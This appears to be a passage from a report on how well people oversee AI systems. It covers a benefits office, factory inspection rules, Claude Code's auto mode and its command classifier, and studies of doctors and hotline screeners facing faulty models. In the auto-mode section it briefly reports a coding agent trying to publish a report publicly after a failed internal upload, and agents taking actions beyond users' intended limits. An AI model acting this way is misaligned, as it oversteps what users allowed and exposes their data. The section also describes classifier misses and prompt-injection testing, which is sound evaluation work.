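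The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in its response to The Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Officers could also skip the independent checks that a directive requires, so the two accounts conflict less about practice than they first seem to.

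Outside researchers have not settled the dispute, and the 90% sample remains a claim by anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautioned that nobody could fully assess the reported claims without access to the army's systems. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film adds testimony about how the army chose and approved targets, but the directors had already published some of it in earlier reports, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

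### When dropping review is right

Review that catches few errors still costs money and delays every claim, so an organisation may be right to end it. The table of the two branches gives a stronger reason to end it than the low override rate does. In the south, clerks catch almost every model error and correct 96 of them, but they also change 99 correct decisions to wrong ones. The branch would therefore send out slightly fewer wrong letters without them.

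Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*, that is, if the error rate *e* exceeds *f*/(*d* + *f*). With a catch rate of 50% and a wrongful override rate of 1%, the break-even error rate is 1.96%. The benefits office's error rate of 2% is barely above that. Its clerks correct 100 wrong decisions and make 98 correct ones wrong, a net gain of two for more than 800 hours of work. If a better model halved the error rate to 1% and the clerks' catch and wrongful override rates stayed the same, they would correct 50 decisions and make 99 wrong.

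This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. If clerks mostly correct refusals that would have cost a family its home, and their own mistakes are mostly small overpayments, the review may be worth keeping even if they introduce more mistakes than they correct. The reverse is also possible. To judge whether the review is worth keeping, an office has to know which mistakes clerks correct and which they introduce.

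Bosch and colleagues' model of how organisations come to trust AI includes "unnecessary friction", which occurs when an organisation has more checks and safeguards than the AI's authority requires. Their example is a bank that insists on human review although its AI only makes suggestions. The bank's representative acknowledged the friction and defended it as a deliberate choice to lower risk. A manager at the benefits office could make the same choice, or could move the clerks' 800 hours to appeals, where claimants have already pointed out possible errors.

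So the argument for dropping review can be sound, but it requires estimating *e*, *d* and *f* separately, and the override rate combines all three.

### Measuring the reviewers and the system

To measure the catch rate, someone outside the clerks' team puts known mistakes into the queue, records how many the clerks catch, and removes the rest before any letter goes out. With 20 planted errors in each branch, the northern clerks would catch about four and the southern clerks about 19, a difference that might not show up even in years of override figures.

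Dividing the number of justified corrections by the catch rate gives an estimate of the model's errors. In the north, with 100 justified corrections a month and a 20% catch rate, the estimate is 500 errors a month. The estimate is rough when the catch rate comes from few planted errors. If clerks caught 20 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, and the model's errors could number from about 350 to 750.

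The method works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. An office that plants misread payslips will learn how well clerks spot misread payslips, but not how well they spot back-payment errors that nobody has thought of. Clerks who know about the test may also look harder while it lasts. That is good for claimants, but the catch rate may fall when the test ends, so the office should keep planting errors.

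In blind second review, a second clerk decides a random selection of files without seeing the model's proposal or the first clerk's decision, and an expert resolves the disagreements. This method does not require anyone to invent errors. Hiding the earlier answers guards against anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

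The overlap between the two clerks' findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose each finds 20 errors in the same 2,000 files, and 10 of these are the same. The first clerk found half of the errors that the second clerk found, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 40 (20 × 20 ÷ 10). Together they found 30, so both missed about 10. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many in a second catch are marked. The calculation assumes that the clerks miss errors independently, so it leaves out any kind of error that neither of them ever notices.

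Random audits with fresh evidence, like those in the American food assistance programme, can find errors that look right to every clerk. They also provide corrected cases after routine review has ended, as long as the sample includes letters that the model released automatically. Audits take more work per file, and the sample has to be large enough to support the office's claim. By the rule of three, the office would need about 600 audited decisions without an error to claim that fewer than 0.5% are wrong. When the stakes are higher, researchers can run a trial that compares results with and without a reviewer, as they have done in breast screening.

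All these results describe the period in which they were collected. An office that drops review on good evidence therefore also needs to decide in advance which later results will bring review back. Otherwise, the people who dropped review will have to interpret the first bad audit after the savings have gone into the budget and the clerks have moved to other work. They can easily blame an unlucky sample, sometimes correctly.

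### Switching rules from factory inspection

Manufacturers have used such rules for decades. ISO 2859-1, an international standard, sets out how a buyer can accept or reject batches of goods by inspecting a sample from each. The buyer chooses an acceptable quality limit, the worst average defect rate they will tolerate over a series of batches. The results of earlier batches determine whether inspection is normal, tightened or reduced.

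The benefits office could treat each week's 2,500 decisions as a batch and set the limit at 1%. Under the standard's usual plan for a batch of this size, normal inspection means checking 125 random decisions and passing the week if no more than three are wrong. Tightened inspection uses the same sample but allows only two errors. Reduced inspection needs a sample of only 50. The 1999 edition of the standard has these switching rules:

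| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail within five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five batches in total fail during tightened inspection; the supplier must improve quality before inspection resumes |
| Normal to reduced | A "switching score" reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees |
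| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, production becomes irregular or other conditions call for it |

In this plan, each week adds three points to the switching score if the sample would also have passed under the next stricter limit, here at most two errors. Any other week resets the score to zero. The office therefore needs ten good weeks in a row before it can reduce inspection, and a single failed week ends the reduction.

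These rules separate good systems from mediocre ones fairly well. If the model's error rate is 0.5%, a weekly sample meets the stricter mark about 97% of the time, and the office has a 77% chance of qualifying for reduced inspection after the first ten weeks. If the error rate is 2%, a sample meets the mark only 54% of the time, so the chance of ten successes in a row is about one in 450.

Steady production also matters for software. A factory that changes its machinery or raw material may no longer produce the goods that earned its good record. The benefits office should likewise return to normal inspection after a model update or a new income rule, without waiting for errors to appear. Under a rule like this, the engineers with the underwater vehicle would have had to repeat their tests.

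The standard also allows stricter limits for more serious kinds of defect. The office could set one limit for small miscalculations and a much lower one for merged records that cost a family its rent, so that many correct small payments could not offset a few disastrous errors.

A factory inspector can usually measure whether a bolt is too short, while an auditor of benefit decisions may overlook an error. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, a model with a 2% error rate appears to have a 1% rate. Its chance of qualifying for reduced inspection after ten weeks rises from about one in 450 to about one in four. The office should therefore plant errors in the auditor's sample as well as in the clerks' queue.

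Even under reduced inspection, the standard requires inspectors to check a sample from the batches, so they keep collecting evidence. The office would have to budget for those audits permanently as part of the cost of running the model. It would also need staff who could resume full review after a failed week. In line with Bainbridge's remedy, clerks could stay in practice by deciding a random share of claims without the model, which would also give the auditor independent answers to compare with the model's.

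## Approval prompts in a coding agent

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic placed a dangerous command among the approval requests shown to about a thousand paid testers, and only about one in seven refused it. The company cited this result when it replaced human approval with an automated check as the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. The commands need checking as well as the code, because a single command can delete a database or publish private files.

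### From asking to checking

Claude Code used to ask the developer for approval each time it wanted to change a file or run a command. Developers could turn these prompts off, though Anthropic advised doing this only in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. On 24 March 2026 Anthropic released a compromise, auto mode, as a research preview, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A second AI model, the classifier, checks commands before they run. It blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's own environment, and lets the rest go ahead. Some routine actions, such as reading project files, skip the check. In one incident at Anthropic, the classifier blocked Claude from putting a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed.

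In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. Version 2.1.283 removed that requirement. It was out by late September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it. In late October, Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

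According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode as of the start of December 2026. Scripts that run without a user present still start in manual mode, as does a configuration for American health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can switch modes at any time, and administrators can fix a default for their organisation.

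In Baum and Laux's terms, auto mode still has a gate, but the classifier operates it and the developer is on the loop. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the developer for approval, which puts her back in the loop. This restoring rule resembles the one in factory inspection that ends reduced checks after a failed batch. But it counts only blocked actions, so a session in which the classifier missed every dangerous command would never trigger it.

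Jeroen Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, wrote that he had chosen to move to auto mode in June and knew what it did. He pointed out that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

### How users were already dropping the prompts

Many users had stopped approving commands one at a time before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

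Anthropic concluded that users were moving from approval to monitoring as they gained experience. Beginners approve every step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate has the same weakness as the override rate: it counts interventions without measuring how many were needed. Most of the reasons Anthropic listed for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% therefore shows that experienced users were paying some attention, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

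The rise may have other causes. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stayed for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who quit early.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* noted that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. That is unremarkable for most turns, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Watching a whole turn of that length would require staying alert beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

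Users also changed their settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. Some such rules cover only one harmless command, but Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

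Auto mode would add a check to those sessions, which had none. It also suspends users' broadest rules while it is on. But Anthropic did not switch people who had deliberately set a different default, so the change did not necessarily reach the users who had removed the most supervision.

### One dangerous command each

Anthropic reported in March, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, they accepted 97%. The rejection rate had more than halved but, like any override rate, it could not show whether Claude had improved or users were checking less. Anthropic therefore planted an error to measure directly how often users caught it.

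The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the prompt. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being evaluated.

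The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
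| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Stopping the six additional commands would have required all 1,053 testers to keep answering prompts throughout their sessions. The calculation assumes that the testers would have been just as attentive if they had known that a classifier was checking too.

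The testers stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed. Perhaps the dangerous commands that the classifier misses also tend to look harmless to people. When two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, an office that estimates hidden errors from the overlap between them will get too low a number. Here, that method gives a total of 978 dangerous commands (143 × 937 ÷ 137) and implies that the testers and the classifier both missed 35 of them, when they actually both missed 110.

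The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is fatigue or habit, but some of the fall could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve quickly get there sooner.

The classifier's mistakes on safe commands also matter. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A wrong block usually causes little disruption, because Claude can try another way of doing the same thing.

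### Commands and plans

Users who reject 3% of commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. The higher rate shows that people often read plans and have something to say about them, but not that they catch more errors in plans. A developer may reject a sensible plan because she has changed her mind or wants to add a detail, and most commands probably deserve approval.

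A plan should be easier to judge than a series of command prompts. It arrives once, in ordinary language, before any work has begun, and the developer can compare it with what she wants. Command prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. Each concerns one small step, and its effects may depend on details that the prompt does not show. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A developer who turns down a plan rejects the approach. If she only refuses a command, the agent may look for another way to do what she did not want done at all. A "don't ask again" button treats approval as a lasting preference. The researchers warn against this because repeated approvals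 may only reflect fatigue.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so knowing the danger evidently does not guarantee attention to the prompt. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the habit is among developers generally.

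As Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code. So even if people approve the plan and inspect the finished code, someone or something has to check the action before it runs. Inspecting finished code is also getting harder. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of it. A reviewer without one can still test whether a change works, but may struggle to see what else it affects.

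People have one advantage over the classifier in that they know what they meant. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents tasks whose instructions often left limits unstated. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files should stay. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits and blocked 19 of 52 that fell within them. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a limit that wasn't in the request or in anything the agents had read, so the checkers had no rule to apply.

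The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and submitted the same actions again. The share of excessive actions that Claude Code's checker missed fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The figures before the change differ from the first run because the checker does not always give the same answer.) When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 attempts. Having the user state the limits in one sentence at the start helped more than using a stronger checking model.

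However, those sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were correct and complete, while real users may forget something. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Together the two studies suggest that people can help most by setting limits, provided the software helps them notice the limits they have left out.

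### Harm in real sessions

The tester study measured only whether people noticed a danger. To see whether harm followed, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored seven on the ten-point severity scale.

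Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode may have caused some or all of this difference, but sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. In May and June, users got auto mode only if they chose it. Those who did may have been more skilled than the others, or may have used it in projects where they had less to lose. They may also have chosen it for long, ambitious tasks with more opportunities for harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode. We also don't know how closely people in the manual sessions reviewed the agent's actions. Users' settings contained so many broad rules that some harmful commands in "manual" sessions may never have produced a prompt.

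The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but adds only modest support to it.

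### What the tester study leaves open

The sample in the tester study is large enough that chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers also may not represent developers at work. They had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer whose database was at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, and they met a dangerous command within a single session. Such commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work, and therefore easier to miss. Even if real developers caught three times as many as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

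Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether everyone pays attention about 14% of the time or a careful minority nearly always does. If such a minority exists, the new default could leave them worse off while helping almost everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged a similar point in March, writing that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

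The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and real ones can be harder to recognise. In the March tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the checker does much worse when it has to infer what the user intended.

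The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

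The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. The bound is closer to 4% if repeats of one scenario nearly always end the same way. Attacks on the same models without auto mode also had an average success rate of only 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence about what the classifier adds.

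Willison argued in March that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature, and that he would rather run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with fixed limits on files and network connections. Anthropic responds that sandboxes are safe but need a lot of upkeep, because users must configure each new capability. A sandbox can also be used with a classifier, to limit the damage from whatever the classifier misses.

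### Where Anthropic still recommends human review

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its documentation suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Given the tester study, this advice makes sense only if people review those few changes much better than the testers reviewed routine prompts. Seeing fewer prompts should help, but probably not enough, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. A developer who knows the database is real and has set aside time to check each step might do better, but nobody in the study was in that position.

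In manual mode, the developer's approval replaces the classifier's check. Requiring both would be safer for a change that could take down a live system, since the classifier alone stopped 800 commands in the study. Users can also write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before using a particular tool, whatever the mode. A team could therefore use auto mode for routine work and still require a person's approval for work on its live database.

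Developers may not make such distinctions on their own. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of task. Someone who usually works in auto mode may stay in it for a risky change, so a team that wants human approval for risky changes would do better to require it in the settings than to rely on each developer to remember.

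In its February study, Anthropic argued against laws that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, saying they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit if there were no such laws, but its later experiment supports the argument, at least for routine commands. The experiment supports it less well outside programming. Anthropic observed that software is unusually easy to supervise because developers can test and compare results before releasing them. Where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, the company expects the move from approval to monitoring to be slower or to take a different form.

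## Doctors and call screeners working with a failing model

Doctors listening for a heart murmur and social workers deciding whether to investigate a family cannot test their answers the way a developer tests a program. If the model they use fails, they have to notice it from the cases in front of them. Researchers have studied whether people notice such failures, once in a laboratory where the model was designed to fail, and once at an American child welfare hotline where a software fault produced wrong scores.

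### An AI that stops recognising heart murmurs

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The paper describes the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors. Each heard 40 recordings, saw two visual displays of each sound and could replay it freely. Before starting, they read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests.

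The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, each half normal and half abnormal. The edited recommendations were right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with the picture of a different one, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

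The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, although the sounds had not become harder. Half of the participants also answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly. In the first block, people and AI together did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people did alone.

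Since there were only two possible answers, participants in the last block were right whenever they rejected the AI's recommendation, so the 58% is also the share of the AI's errors that they caught. Yet after the experiment only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Many participants evidently disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that it was broken.

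A log of their answers would have made the failure easier to see. In the first block, one recommendation in ten was wrong and participants were 81% accurate, so they must have rejected between 9% and 29% of the recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong ones. By the last block they rejected 58%. A sudden rise like this is a good reason to check the system, although a low override rate proves little.

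Participants' confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, confidence in these unaided answers also fell, although the answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy gave the AI an authority that its recommendations no longer justified.

Unlike in a clinic, the participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information that might have contradicted the AI. Real failures may be subtler than a steady fall to zero, or may come and go. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so the researchers cannot rule out order effects or tell how much of the last block's result came from the mismatched pictures. More than a third of the participants were still students, though neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed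 the findings. Schlicker and colleagues expect that fatigue and time pressure would make a failure even harder to notice in a hospital.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is meant to reduce such deference. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to work this way. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, although the researchers had expected cognitive forcing to help.

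The AI was wrong about every sound in that block, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Writing down a judgement evidently did not make people stand by it. But each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap of 12 or 13 points is uncertain. The true effect of judging first in that block could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 27 points to a gain of two. The result is good evidence against a large benefit, but weak evidence of harm.

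Radiology residents behaved similarly in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. They read mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their assessment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

First answers can still be useful if someone else compares them with the AI's. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the participants' unaided answers contradicted the AI more than half the time. A hospital that stored such answers could detect a failure of this size within days, even if no doctor reported it. Schlicker and colleagues add that answering first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time.

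### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Call screeners decide which reports to investigate. Before August 2016, they searched the county's records by hand and dismissed 27% of the highest-risk reports while investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county then gave them a model that turns hundreds of items from those records into a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, the score reflected the chance that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the software marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

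The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores. Its database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate.

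Screeners investigated 66% of all reports that the software marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. The gap was wider when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

These decisions also look sound by a measure that does not depend on the model. After an investigation, a social worker who has not seen the score decides whether to open a case. Among investigated reports in the same band of displayed scores, more than half of those whose score was too low led to an open case, compared with 15% of the others.

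Screeners were worse at compensating for scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports that had correctly received the same score. They therefore protected children from missed dangers better than families from needless investigations. A family can need an investigation even if its correct score is below 18, so the 57% is not an error rate.

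The screeners may not have known that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that workers might have detected the fault if the software had displayed the inputs behind each score, which suggests that they did not detect it. As in the heart-sound experiment, people corrected some individual errors without identifying the failure that caused them.

### Why the screeners resisted

The most natural explanation is that the screeners had information beyond the score. They heard the allegation and could open the same county records that the software was misreading. They had also learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider these the likely reasons but could not test them because they studied past decisions.

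The data offer partial evidence that screeners used the tool but also drew on other information. After the tool was introduced, the share of reports investigated stayed at about 45% overall but rose from 58% to 71% among those with a correct removal score of 18 or more, so the tool seems to have influenced screeners' decisions. They also recognised dangerous cases with misleadingly low scores. Among reports that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

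But if the displayed score made no difference in these high-risk cases, it is unclear why screeners investigated more of them once they had the tool. Something else may have changed at the hotline in August 2016, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a change in policy or in the kinds of calls.

Screeners may also have formed their own view of each case and given every score limited weight, without detecting that any particular score was wrong. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found a similar pattern. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too heavily on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed a decision to match a score.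 Workers like these would resist many correct scores as well as many wrong ones.

On either account, the screeners needed a source of information besides the score. The participants in the heart-sound experiment also had one, their own hearing, but many still deferred to the AI. The kind of information may explain the difference. A screener who sees four earlier reports in a family's file has a fact that contradicts a low score, while a doctor who thinks she hears a murmur has only an impression, and replaying the recording gives her no new evidence. The two settings also differed in other ways. The screeners were experienced staff deciding about real children, and most of the wrong scores they saw were only slightly wrong, so the comparison makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it.

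The county still uses the tool but has changed it considerably. A second version followed in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), and later versions predict only removal from the home. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two protocols that hide the score from the screener. Under the "high-risk protocol", the software selects an investigation by default if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16. Under the "low-risk protocol", it selects dismissal by default if the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they do so regularly.

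The county reads the study of the fault as evidence that its staff do not rely too much on the tool. But the screeners in that study mostly saw a number and had previously worked without one. Screeners who joined later lack that experience, and under the protocols a supervisor has to change the selected answer to disagree. The county's report also cites interviews published in 2022, in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. A new study would be needed to show whether today's staff would resist wrong scores as well as their predecessors did.

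### What experience and feedback add

Experience does seem to help radiologists resist a model's wrong suggestions, but only up to a point. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure how well the radiologists would have done alone.

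A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called normal scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when the AI raised a false alarm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% in both cases. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experience gives full protection.

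An AI can also lead readers to collect less information of their own. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers found 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed. They also looked at those cancers less. A radiologist who has the whole image may still not examine the part that would prove the AI wrong.

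None of these readers learned after each case whether they had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that information and found that many still trusted a useless classification. In two online experiments, 105 and then 118 physicians treated fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second.

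| | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients the physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness as physicians judged it (0–100) | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

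The physicians' own choices help explain why the feedback did not correct them. In the first experiment, a physician who treated patients at these average rates would see about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover, but only about 14 of the "low" ones. The labels would seem right, but the gap arose only because she treated fewer of the "low" patients with a drug that worked. To find the mistake, she would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only. In the second experiment, she would have to compare treated with untreated patients, but she would have left only six or seven of the "high" group untreated.

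Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through an online platform and took their word about their profession. The physicians knew nothing about the disease beyond its label and the outcomes, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. The researchers acknowledge that trusting it at first may therefore have been sensible. The physicians' rating of the drug, 68 out of 100, is harder to defend because patients recovered just as often without it.

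Doctors can also miss a pattern of this kind in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff using the model did not detect its poor performance across patients. An outside evaluation found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

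### When a person and an AI do worse than the better of the two

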